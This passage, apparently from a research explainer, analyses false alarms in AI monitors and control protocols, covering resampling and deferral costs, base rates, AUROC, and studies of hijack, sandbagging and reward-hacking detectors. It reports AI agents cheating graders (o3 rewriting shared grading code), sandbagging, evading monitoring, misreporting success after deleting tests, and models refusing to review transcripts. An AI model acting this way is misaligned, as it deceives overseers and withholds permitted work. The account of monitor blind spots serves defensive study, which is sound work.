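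The gap in the formula is the gap on flagged tasks, which may be larger than the gap on all tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the trusted model's work on them is worth 90% as much as the stronger model's. The other half are hard, and there it is worth only 30% as much. The average is still 60%. But if the monitor flags 8% of the hard tasks and 2% of the easy ones, the overall false positive rate is still 5% while the loss is

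(½ × 8% × 70%) + (½ × 2% × 10%) = 2.9%

The extra 0.9 points are the covariance between the chance of a flag and the size of the gap. If the hard tasks are also worth three times as much as the easy ones, the loss rises to about 4.3%. Monitors plausibly do flag hard tasks more often, since they tend to be longer and less familiar.

Weaker models tend to fall further behind on harder work in relative terms. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) lists success rates for two older models of different sizes, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model solved 27% per attempt and the large one 48%, so the small model's rate was 56% of the large one's. On a harder set of programming contest problems, the rates were 2.1% and 7.4%, a ratio of 28%. The absolute gap was smaller on the harder set, however, because the large model also failed nearly every time.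 Replacing a falsely flagged response with a weaker model's therefore loses the most work on tasks that the stronger model can usually do and the weaker one usually can't, and almost none on tasks that neither model can do.

### Another attempt

Resampling looks like the cheapest response. If every honest attempt has the same chance f of a false flag, independently of the others, the company needs a first extra attempt with probability f, a second with probability f², and so on. The expected number of extra attempts is

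f + f² + f³ + … = f/(1 − f)

which is about 0.053 when f = 5%. If an attempt costs $2 in computing, the company spends about $105 a day on 53 extra attempts, or 0.5% of the value of its work, and every task gets done in the end.

Most research on this kind of retrying concerns correctness and not safety. In repeated sampling, a model produces attempts until a checker, such as a set of software tests or another model, accepts one. An early large study, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), warned that software tests can both pass wrong solutions and fail right ones. (Papers on repeated sampling often use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which is the opposite of its meaning for monitors.)

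Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N independent attempts:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here, s is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted. The first factor is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt.

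Suppose a model is right half the time and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers. If the checker also rejects 5% of correct answers, success falls from 50% to 47.5% with one attempt, from 82.6% to 80.8% with three, and from 90.9% to 90.5% with no limit on attempts. With enough attempts, resampling therefore recovers most of the work that random false rejections would otherwise lose. It does not fix wrong acceptances, which cap success at about 91% in this example.

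In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of accepting faulty solutions to programming problems. They gave a correct accepted solution a reward of 1 and a faulty one a penalty between 0 and 8. Even assuming computing cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A problem that needs many attempts is usually hard, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be faulty.

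Average error rates are good enough for comparing checkers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired twelve models as solvers with the same twelve as checkers, and resampled up to ten times. An estimate from a single round of checking predicted which pairs gained most from resampling. But these results are averages over sets of problems, and the f/(1 − f) formula does not hold for individual tasks.

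### When the task itself triggers the flag

A monitor may flag an output because of what the task requires. If a user asks an agent to delete old customer records, every honest attempt contains a deletion, and the monitor may flag them all. In that case the flags aren't independent, and trying again won't produce an output that the monitor accepts.

Suppose 4% of the company's tasks trigger a flag on every attempt, and each attempt at the others has about a 1% chance of a random flag. The false positive rate on first attempts is still 5%, so that rate alone can't distinguish this case from one where flags are independent. With a limit of three retries, independent flags would leave about six tasks in a million unfinished. Here 4% remain unfinished, and the number of extra attempts rises from 53 to 130 a day. After one flag, there is an 80% chance that the task will be flagged on every attempt.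 After a second flag, the chance is 99.7%, so a third attempt is rarely useful.

Stroebl and colleagues considered wrongful rejections less of a problem, since a model can always produce more samples. They noted one exception, a checker that rejects every correct solution to a task, but were unsure whether it occurred in practice. It occurred in *VerifierBench*, where Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a checking program for each of 222 tasks and ran the programs on hidden solutions, including several valid ones per task. In the records of nine models, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given. One program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that all nine valid solutions used, so the program rejected them all.

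Those figures probably overstate the problem for a typical monitor. Many of the valid solutions were cosmetic variations on one original, so they were more alike than a model's fresh attempts would be, and the agents wrote a new checker for every task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a weaker but still substantial effect for checkers of mathematical answers. Across eight attempts at the same problem, the checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the checker fails on all eight attempts or none. Differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of that correlation.

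Differences in difficulty are enough to make the formula inaccurate, even if the attempts at each problem are independent. In another result from the survey, a checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. At these rates, a correct answer would need about one extra attempt on the hardest problems and almost none on the easiest. When rates differ between tasks, applying f/(1 − f) to the average rate always gives too low a figure, because f/(1 − f) rises more steeply as f increases.

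People often make the same mistake when they estimate how much retrying helps after the model itself gets something wrong. Iyengar gives the example of a model that solved 27% of mathematics problems per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A company with a limited number of retries should use them on the tasks most likely to pass next time. Bae's model does this by lowering a task's estimated chance of passing after each failure. Bae finds that good information about the tasks matters more than the exact rule for dividing up attempts. The benefit of that information hardly changed when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers at random. However, Bae assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true when something in the task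 itself causes the flag. An agent that learns why the monitor blocked it may do better, because it can change its approach instead of repeating it.

### False flags over long tasks

So far the monitor has checked each task once. A monitor that checks every action has many chances to raise a false alarm during a long task. If each of n harmless actions has an independent chance f of a flag, the chance of at least one is

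1 − (1 − f)^n

At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's monitor, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false flag. To lower that chance to 5%, the monitor would need a rate of about one in 3,900.

Flags from the same task may well be related, however. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold whatever the relationship is. The chance of at least one flag is lowest, at f, if a task with one flag has a flag on every action. It is highest, at n × f (or 100% if that is smaller), if no task ever has two. The last column of the table shows how wide these limits are at a rate of 0.4%:

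| Checked actions | Average false flags | Chance of at least one, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.4–4% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.4–20% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.4–80% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 0.4–100% |

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) compares the formula for independent flags with real flags. One AI agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and a second agent pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal the secret. A monitor read the first agent's internal activations each time it was about to write. Raghav set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of harmless calls to the model. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls, so independent flags would have affected about 69% of them. The monitor flagged 30 of these 51 episodes (59%).

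This is only weak evidence of clustering on its own. With 51 episodes, chance could produce a gap of that size, and the 69% is approximate because it uses the median length for every episode. But the differences between scenarios also suggest clustering. The monitor flagged 1.9% of the calls in refusing episodes when the secret was a reserve price and 14.3% when it was an integration code, which suggests that the flag rate depended heavily on the task. The independent formula still gives a fairly good rough estimate, and its main result holds: a 5% rate per call means a false flag in most long episodes.

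Clustering doesn't change the average number of false flags, which is still n × f. A company that reviews each flagged action has just as many reviews to do, although bursts of flags make the queue longer. Clustering reduces the work lost if one flag halts the whole task, because fewer tasks have a flag, but increases it if the AI tries again after a flag, because the monitor keeps flagging the same tasks.

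Halting the task at the first flag sacrifices a lot of either useful work or safety. To halt only about one refusing episode in twenty, Raghav had to make the threshold so strict that the monitor caught 26% of the episodes in which the agent leaked the secret, down from 87% at the original threshold.

How much of the task the trusted model takes over matters just as much. Suppose the trusted model's work is worth 60% as much as the stronger model's, and every action contributes equally to the result. If the trusted model replaces only the flagged actions, a 0.4% false positive rate reduces the value of the result by 0.16%. If it takes over the rest of the task after the first flag, it does about 31% of the actions in a 200-action task on average, which reduces the value by 12.5%.

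### The three responses on one workload

The table below compares the three responses across the company's 1,000 tasks. The middle column uses the simplest assumptions, and the last column shows the result when one of those assumptions is wrong.

| Response | Simple calculation | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | $250 a day (1.25%), plus delay | With one reviewer, the wait grows without limit |
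| Deferring to the trusted model | $400 (2%) | $580 (2.9%) if the monitor flags hard tasks four times as often |
| Resampling | $105 (0.5%) | $1,060 (5.3%) if four in five flags recur on every attempt |

Resampling goes from the cheapest response to the most expensive, mainly because the company loses 40 tasks worth $20 each. The false positive rate is 5% in both cases, so a company choosing a response also needs to know how often a second attempt at a flagged task passes. It can estimate this by resampling a few dozen flagged tasks. Each response also affects how much harm gets through, so the one that loses the least work is not always the best.

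Which response is cheaper also depends on the task's value. A review costs $5 whatever the task is worth, while deferring to the trusted model loses 40% of the task's value. Deferring is therefore cheaper for tasks worth less than $12.50, and review is cheaper for tasks worth more, as long as the delay is short.

The company can also combine the responses by retrying each flagged task once and sending only those that fail twice to a reviewer or the trusted model. A retry is worthwhile if its chance of passing, multiplied by the cost of the other response, is more than the cost of the retry. If flags are independent, a $2 retry has a 95% chance of avoiding the $8 loss from deferring, for an expected saving of $7.60. If four in five flags recur, the chance falls to about 20% and the expected saving to $1.60, so the company should defer straight away.

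## How many alarms are false in controlled tests

The company assumed the 5% false positive rate in its calculations. To measure a real monitor's recall and false positive rate, researchers run it on transcripts, which are records of what a user asked and what a model did. They then compare its verdicts with labels marking which transcripts contain harm.

The labels can come from people who read the transcripts or from a program that checks whether an attack succeeded. Researchers can also label a transcript by how they produced it, for example by telling a model to misbehave. Mistakes in the labels distort the error rates. If a monitor flags harm that the labellers overlooked, the test counts the alarm as a false positive.

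Researchers also have to choose a threshold. Some set it to give a false positive rate of 5% and report the recall, while others set it to catch 80% of known attacks and report the false positive rate. Many monitors output only yes or no, so testing them gives a single false positive rate and a single recall figure.

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful cases than real work does, because measuring recall requires many harmful examples. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. The extra harmful cases inflate precision, so researchers need to recalculate it for a realistic base rate. None of the eleven evaluations varied the share of attacks on the same test.

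### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from a level where the monitor flags nothing to one where it flags everything. This area equals the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one.

Suppose a monitor scores three harmful transcripts 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones 8, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each harmful transcript with each harmless one gives twelve pairs. The harmful transcript scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

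AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors across test sets but can't show what share of alarms will be false when harm is rare. In the normal model, the company's monitor has an AUROC of 0.96, but only one in 630 of its flags was correct at the original threshold.

AUROC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, because it is the average recall over all of them. If a company can tolerate a rate of at most 1%, it will only use the first hundredth of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A monitor could give its highest scores to 1% of harmless outputs and rank every harmful output just below them. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 1% would catch no harmful outputs. Another monitor might score half of the harmful outputs above everything else and score the remaining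 outputs at random. It could catch that half without any false alarms, even though its AUROC would be only 0.75.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The monitor's AUROC was nearly the same with Llama 3.3 70B (0.930) as with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934). Under the monitor's own yes-or-no rule, both versions caught about nine in ten hijacked runs, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about 10% of the Llama version's flags would be correct, compared with 32% of the Claude version's.

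### Trading misses for false alarms

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, contains 3,010 samples, half of them harmless. Each harmful sample has a harmless counterpart, and the samples fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations** include answers to harmful requests and insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias** covers cases where a model could answer a question correctly but switched to a wrong answer after a hint, such as a user claiming to be certain of it.
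- **Specification gaming** means exploiting a flaw in how the work is judged, for example by adding notes that tell an automated reviewer what score to give.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors. The share of misbehaviour they missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The correlation is only moderate, so the models differed in how well they recognised misbehaviour as well as in how readily they flagged it.

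Changing the prompt had a similar effect. In one version, the monitor only had to say whether it detected misbehaviour. In the other, it also had to quote evidence. The table gives the results for four of the models:

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
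| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

The first three models caught more misbehaviour when asked for evidence, but they also raised many more false alarms. Gemini's recall minus its false positive rate fell from 49 points to 35, so the change did more than move the threshold. Yang and colleagues suggest that a request for evidence encourages a monitor to read too much into quotable text. They conclude that changing the prompt mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other, but both error rates fell for Qwen3-14B.

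When half the samples were harmful, 70% of Gemini's flags under the simpler prompt were correct. If 1% of samples were harmful, the same error rates would mean that 2.3% of its flags were correct.

Some of these false alarms may come from how the researchers built the test. For the harmful requests, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared and labeled the preferred one harmless. The preferred answer can still be harmful, in which case the monitor is right to flag it. In the specification gaming category, the harmless sample comes from a model that ignored a temptation to cheat, but the request still contains the temptation. Gemini flagged 55% of the harmless samples in this category and 18% of those in the sycophancy category.

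A monitor's error rates on one category of problem are also a poor guide to its rates on another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Training reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to almost none, with a false positive rate of 3%. But the trained model missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks.

### Stronger monitors and longer transcripts

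Yang and colleagues mainly chose cheap models, and stronger ones have come out since. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested GPT-5 and several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They used transcripts that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected from AI agents working on technical tasks. METR's human reviewers had labelled the transcripts for misbehaviour such as reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (hiding an ability).

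In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 model had to solve a programming contest problem. It noticed that it shared some code with the grader and changed that code so that every submission would pass. All the models that reviewed this transcript recognised the cheating.

At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not apply to models that hide their abilities without being told to, because most of the sandbagging transcripts came from models that researchers had told to sabotage the task. The researchers then removed the instruction from the models' written reasoning.

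Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the transcripts. A refusal can become a false alarm. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to judge an action in the AlignmentCheck test, Abbasi and colleagues counted the refusal as a flag, which was the monitor's default. Excluding refusals lowered the false positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so they caused about a quarter of the false alarms.

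OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives a projection at scale of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would be a precision of 40%. It also reports that GPT-5's recall for reward hacking is 98%. At that recall and a 5% false positive rate, precision would be 40% if about 3.3% of transcripts contained reward hacking. If one in 1,000 did, the auditor would raise 51 false alarms for every real catch.

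Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are not a feasible way to catch nearly all misbehaviour, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate can tolerate more false alarms because researchers can subtract the number they expect:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

where t is the recall and f is the false positive rate. If an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 8% of transcripts, about 3.2% of them contain misbehaviour, although nobody knows which ones.

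The subtraction works less well when misbehaviour is rare. If the researchers assumed a false positive rate of 5.5% instead of 5%, their estimate would fall from 3.2% to 2.7%, which is still useful. But if only 0.1% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, an error of half a percentage point could make the estimate 0.6% or push it below zero.

### High scores on test sets full of failures

A useless monitor can have high precision on a test set made up mostly of failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines agents that leave a task unfinished without any error message. These failures are not necessarily harmful, but a monitor that looks for them faces the same problem with base rates. The researchers asked a language model, Mistral-Small-24B, to rate how likely it was that each of 660 runs had failed. The model gave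 640 runs the maximum rating, including all 64 that had succeeded. Because the other 596 runs had failed, 90% of the maximum ratings were correct, which is no better than picking runs at random.

Naagarajan and Streif's own detector did much better. It measures how far a run departs from known successful runs, using the agent's internal activations, the text it wrote and any tool errors. On a set of 165 runs, 87% of which had failed, it caught 63% of the failures with a false positive rate of 10%, and 98% of its flags were correct. They calculated that the share of correct flags would drop to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 5%, would raise these shares to 38% and 10%, but the detector would then catch 58% of failures.

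These figures are uncertain because only 21 of the 165 runs were successful. A 10% false positive rate on 21 runs means about two false alarms, so the true rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If 1% of runs fail, precision could then be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

Accuracy measures that include precision have the same weakness. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from the early steps of a plan that it will end in something unethical, such as rigging university admissions. Each step looks acceptable by itself. The benchmark ranks monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall. Half the plans are harmless, so a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667. The small model Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly that in all five subject areas, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.613.

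The benchmark also reports precision at a base rate of 8% unethical plans, which changes the order of the monitors. Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815), but at the lower base rate only 35% of Gemma's flags would be correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%, but it missed 31% of the unethical plans, while Gemma missed 14%. None of the monitors met the modest standard of missing at most 25% of unethical plans and being right in at least 70% of its flags.

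A monitor with 100% precision on a test set may have lower precision in use. If it raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, with GPT-5.4's recall and one harmful case in every 10,000, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The 8% is an estimate of how many user requests are malicious, not of how often models misbehave. The benchmark's creators acknowledge the difference and use the figure as the closest substitute they could find.

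### How the choice of harmless cases changes precision

Abbasi and colleagues show that precision can also vary widely at a single base rate. They tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions in which attackers hijack some of the agents. One detector, a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent used and on features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879.

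The researchers chose the threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, the detector caught 77% of the hijacks and flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so four in five of its flags were correct. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

The choice of threshold accounts for much of this. Under the normal model, a detector with the same AUROC and a false positive rate of 1% would raise about two false alarms for every true one, but it would catch only a quarter of the hijacks. A detector that read the tool calls in sequence had a somewhat higher AUROC of 0.936. With its threshold set the same way, it flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions and caught 68% of hijacks, so it would raise about three false alarms for every true one.

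In this test, 27% of the harmless sessions were "hard negatives", which a detector can easily mistake for attacks. The rest were ordinary. The simple detector flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard ones. At the same 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were hard. A researcher could therefore raise the measured precision of the same detector, at the same threshold, from 7.6% to 11.7% by leaving out the hard negatives.

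Failed attacks make false positives harder to define. If an agent reads an attacker's instructions and ignores them, its actions are harmless, but a security team may still want to know about the attempt. The simple detector flagged 22% of such sessions. Abbasi and colleagues reported these sessions separately, so the 12.2 figure excludes them.

### From test sets to real work

The table below gives the precision of several of these monitors at two base rates. The monitors look for different kinds of harm in different material, so the table does not rank them.

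| Monitor and test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash on AutoMonitor-Bench | 85% | 36% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Simple hijack detector on AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma3-27B on PreAct-Bench | 86% | 14% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Naagarajan and Streif's failure detector | 63% | 10% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Hall and Thompson's best auditors, sandbagging | 80% | 5% | 25% | 1.6% |
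| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 2.3% |

Only a study of real work can show which of the two base rates is closer to real use, because in a controlled test the researchers decide how much harm to include. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them. In about another 2%, agents severely misrepresented their success, for example by reporting that they had converted a set of tests when they had deleted one. The 2% column may be about right for these kinds of misbehaviour, but successful hijacking and deliberate sabotage may be much rarer. False positives can also inflate estimates of the base rate. If a study wrongly counted 1% of harmless sessions as misbehaviour, about half of the sessions behind a 2% estimate would be false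 positives.

A company's harmless work will also differ from the harmless cases in a test. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo but 31% of harmless sessions on AgentDrift. If 2% of AgentDrift sessions were harmful, 5.4% of its flags would be correct. New tools can also raise the false positive rate. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the simple detector, its false positive rate on AgentDrift rose from 19% to 66%.

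An excellent result may come from a quirk of the test material. A detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and raised no false alarms. But the sessions came from templates that differed between categories, so the detector could rely on irrelevant words. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, the same detector did about as well as chance, and at its original threshold it flagged nothing.

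These results also don't measure how much false alarms disrupt work, because the monitors score recorded transcripts. The tests count all false alarms equally. At a 2% base rate, the simple hijack detector would flag about 203 of every 1,000 sessions and find 15 hijacks. If each review costs $5, as in the company's calculations, reviewing the flagged sessions would cost about $66 per hijack found.

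Reviewing a long transcript can cost far more. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a 2026 hack involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This works out to about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on analysing other files. At $300 each, reviews would cost about $4,000 for every hijack the simple detector found.

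## What sets off false alarms and what reduces them

Researchers can look for the causes of false alarms by changing one thing about the transcript or the monitor and keeping the rest the same. A developer who knows the cause can sometimes remove it without raising the threshold, which would make the monitor miss more harm.

### Honest failures that look like cheating

An agent's score can exceed its real progress because it cheated or because it made mistakes. Mistakes are far more common, so a monitor that confuses the two will raise many false alarms. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task to measure this confusion. An agent had to work out from delivery records how much of each order had arrived, record the answer with its evidence, and submit a report. It could see its score, the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat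 by removing unfinished orders from the report or by marking an order complete without evidence.

Cheating and honest mistakes can produce the same scores. In one run with six orders, the agent finished three and removed the other three from its report. In another run with six orders, it recorded all six and marked them complete, but it got two quantities wrong and left evidence out of a third entry. Both runs had a visible score of 100% and real progress of 50%. To tell such runs apart, Kezendirane replayed each one in a simulator and undid any cheating. Putting the removed orders back lowers the first run's score to 50%. The second run's score stays at 100% because it contained no cheating to undo.

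A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then attempted the task 60 times. It tried to cheat in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. In 29 of the honest failures, the visible score was higher than the real progress. Kezendirane gave the same records of these runs to two monitors, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One prompt listed the two forbidden actions, and the other defined cheating as anything that raises the score without real progress.

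| Monitor | Prompt | Cheating runs caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Forbidden actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Depending on the prompt, the small monitor, Llama, either flagged more than half of the honest failures or missed most of the cheating. Switching to Gemini helped more than changing the prompt. With the second prompt, the AUROC for telling cheating from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.64 for Llama and 0.80 for Gemini. The evidence is thin, since there were only 14 cheating runs and the 95% interval for Gemini is 0.66 to 0.93. Gemini also completed the task itself in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for Llama. That may be why it recognised honest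 mistakes, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Confusing failure with cheating does not explain all of the small monitor's false alarms. In a larger set of runs by another agent, Llama with the first prompt flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. In almost all of those failures, the visible score was lower than the real progress, so an inflated score cannot have set off the alarms. The monitor seems to have flagged a lot of ordinary work, and slightly more of it when the task had failed.

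Gemini had a low false positive rate, but it missed all 30 scripted runs in which the agent raised its score by adding extra orders to the report and completing them. Neither prompt mentioned this method, and Gemini failed to flag it even though most of its explanations described the extra orders correctly. In the 25-run replication, Llama flagged every case when it read the plain log, and it flagged none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But its explanations all wrongly described the agent as removing orders, so a reviewer who checked them might well dismiss a correct alarm.

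### Suspicious words and invented rules

Some harmless text sets off a monitor because it contains words common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested safety classifiers on harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. The false positive rate of one classifier, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. Another, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms on the prompts, so developers can avoid this problem.

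A monitor can also apply a rule too broadly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well language models grade the steps of an agent's work, describes models that marked correct steps as wrong because they over-interpreted a rule or applied a constraint that did not exist.

### Long transcripts

Monitors also get worse as transcripts get longer. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with transcripts of an agent that reads a user's email to find out how much she owes her friends and then pays them. They added irrelevant email and file searches to lengthen the transcripts, some to more than 50,000 tokens. They paired each harmful transcript with a harmless one that was identical except for the violation, such as a payment to a misspelled address or a large transfer split into three smaller ones. Monitors rated each transcript's suspiciousness from 1 to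 5.

Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of seven models in the study, the average scores of the two groups were nearly equal in the longest transcripts. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold would flag about the same share of harmful and harmless transcripts.

To remedy this, the researchers separated finding the facts from judging them. One call to the model reads the whole transcript and extracts facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. A separate call receives only those facts and gives the rating. With this method, harmful transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens scored over 1.5 points higher than harmless ones for most kinds of violation. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex kinds.

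The comparison gave the new method an advantage, however. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation, whereas the standard monitor had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Three of the four prompts required a pass-or-fail verdict as well as the facts, so the first call did some of the judging.

In a later, fairer test, *Write Once, Check Many*, some of the same researchers (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) had a 12-billion-parameter model write a factual record of each transcript before it received the rules to check. The same model then compared the record with a rule, such as a ban on emailing addresses the user never mentioned. The main test used 300 transcripts with a median length of about 28,000 tokens, and four rules that each depended on several facts. With thresholds set to keep the false positive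 rate at or below 10%, this method caught 60% of violations. The same model caught 6% when it reread the full transcripts, and a 31-billion-parameter model caught 45%.

The difference is smaller across all thresholds, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the written records and 0.71 for each of the two models that reread the transcripts. Most of that gain came from a single rule about email recipients. The smaller model did about as well with the transcripts as with the records when it had to list the relevant actions before deciding. The benefit seems to come largely from setting out the facts before judging, which a developer can have a model do by changing the prompt.

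Written records save tokens when there are many rules to check. Checking one rule took about 34,000 tokens with a record and 30,000 by rereading the transcript. Checking eight rules separately took at most 50,000 tokens with a record and 240,000 by rereading. But any fact missing from the record is missing from every later check. On computer-use tasks, where much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, the AUROC was 0.77 with records and 0.90 with full transcripts. Records also did worse on rules about what a message said.

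Showing the monitor less of the history has little effect when transcripts are short. In *StepShield* (2026), which used runs of at most 20 steps, recall was 62% for a model given the five preceding steps and 60% for one given all of them.

### Telling a better monitor from a stricter one

Most remedies change recall as well as the false positive rate, so a drop in false alarms does not by itself show that a monitor has improved. In the normal model, the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless outputs measures how well the monitor distinguishes them, wherever it sets its threshold. In standard deviations, this distance is

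separation = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share x of the curve below it. The company's monitor has a separation of about 2.49 at both its original threshold and the stricter one. Raising the threshold cut false alarms by 96% but made the monitor no better at recognising harm.

A remedy that increases the separation between the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless activity lets it miss less harm at the same false positive rate. A remedy that leaves the separation unchanged can only trade false alarms for missed harm, or the reverse, although the new balance may suit the company better. Estimates of the separation are rough, because real scores may not follow the normal distribution that the calculation assumes and many tests are small. But if recall rises and the false positive rate falls, the monitor has improved on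 that test, however the scores are distributed.

### Checking only some actions

A gate is a set of rules that takes little compute to run and selects which actions a language model will check. It might select any command that deletes files, or any message sent outside the company after the agent has read sensitive data. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested gates on 149 recorded runs, 81 of them harmful, in which agents did office tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the actions, and a run counted as flagged if the model labeled one action malicious or three suspicious.

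| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Checks per run | Tokens per run | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.2 | 47,800 | 2.1 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 34,000 | 0.8 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.3 | 14,600 | 2.2 |

The untuned gate selected for checking every action that could change something or send information out. This reduced the number of checks by only a fifth, while recall fell by more than half and the false positive rate did not improve. To tune the gate, a language model reviewed missed harm and false alarms on 80 other runs and rewrote the rules over five rounds.

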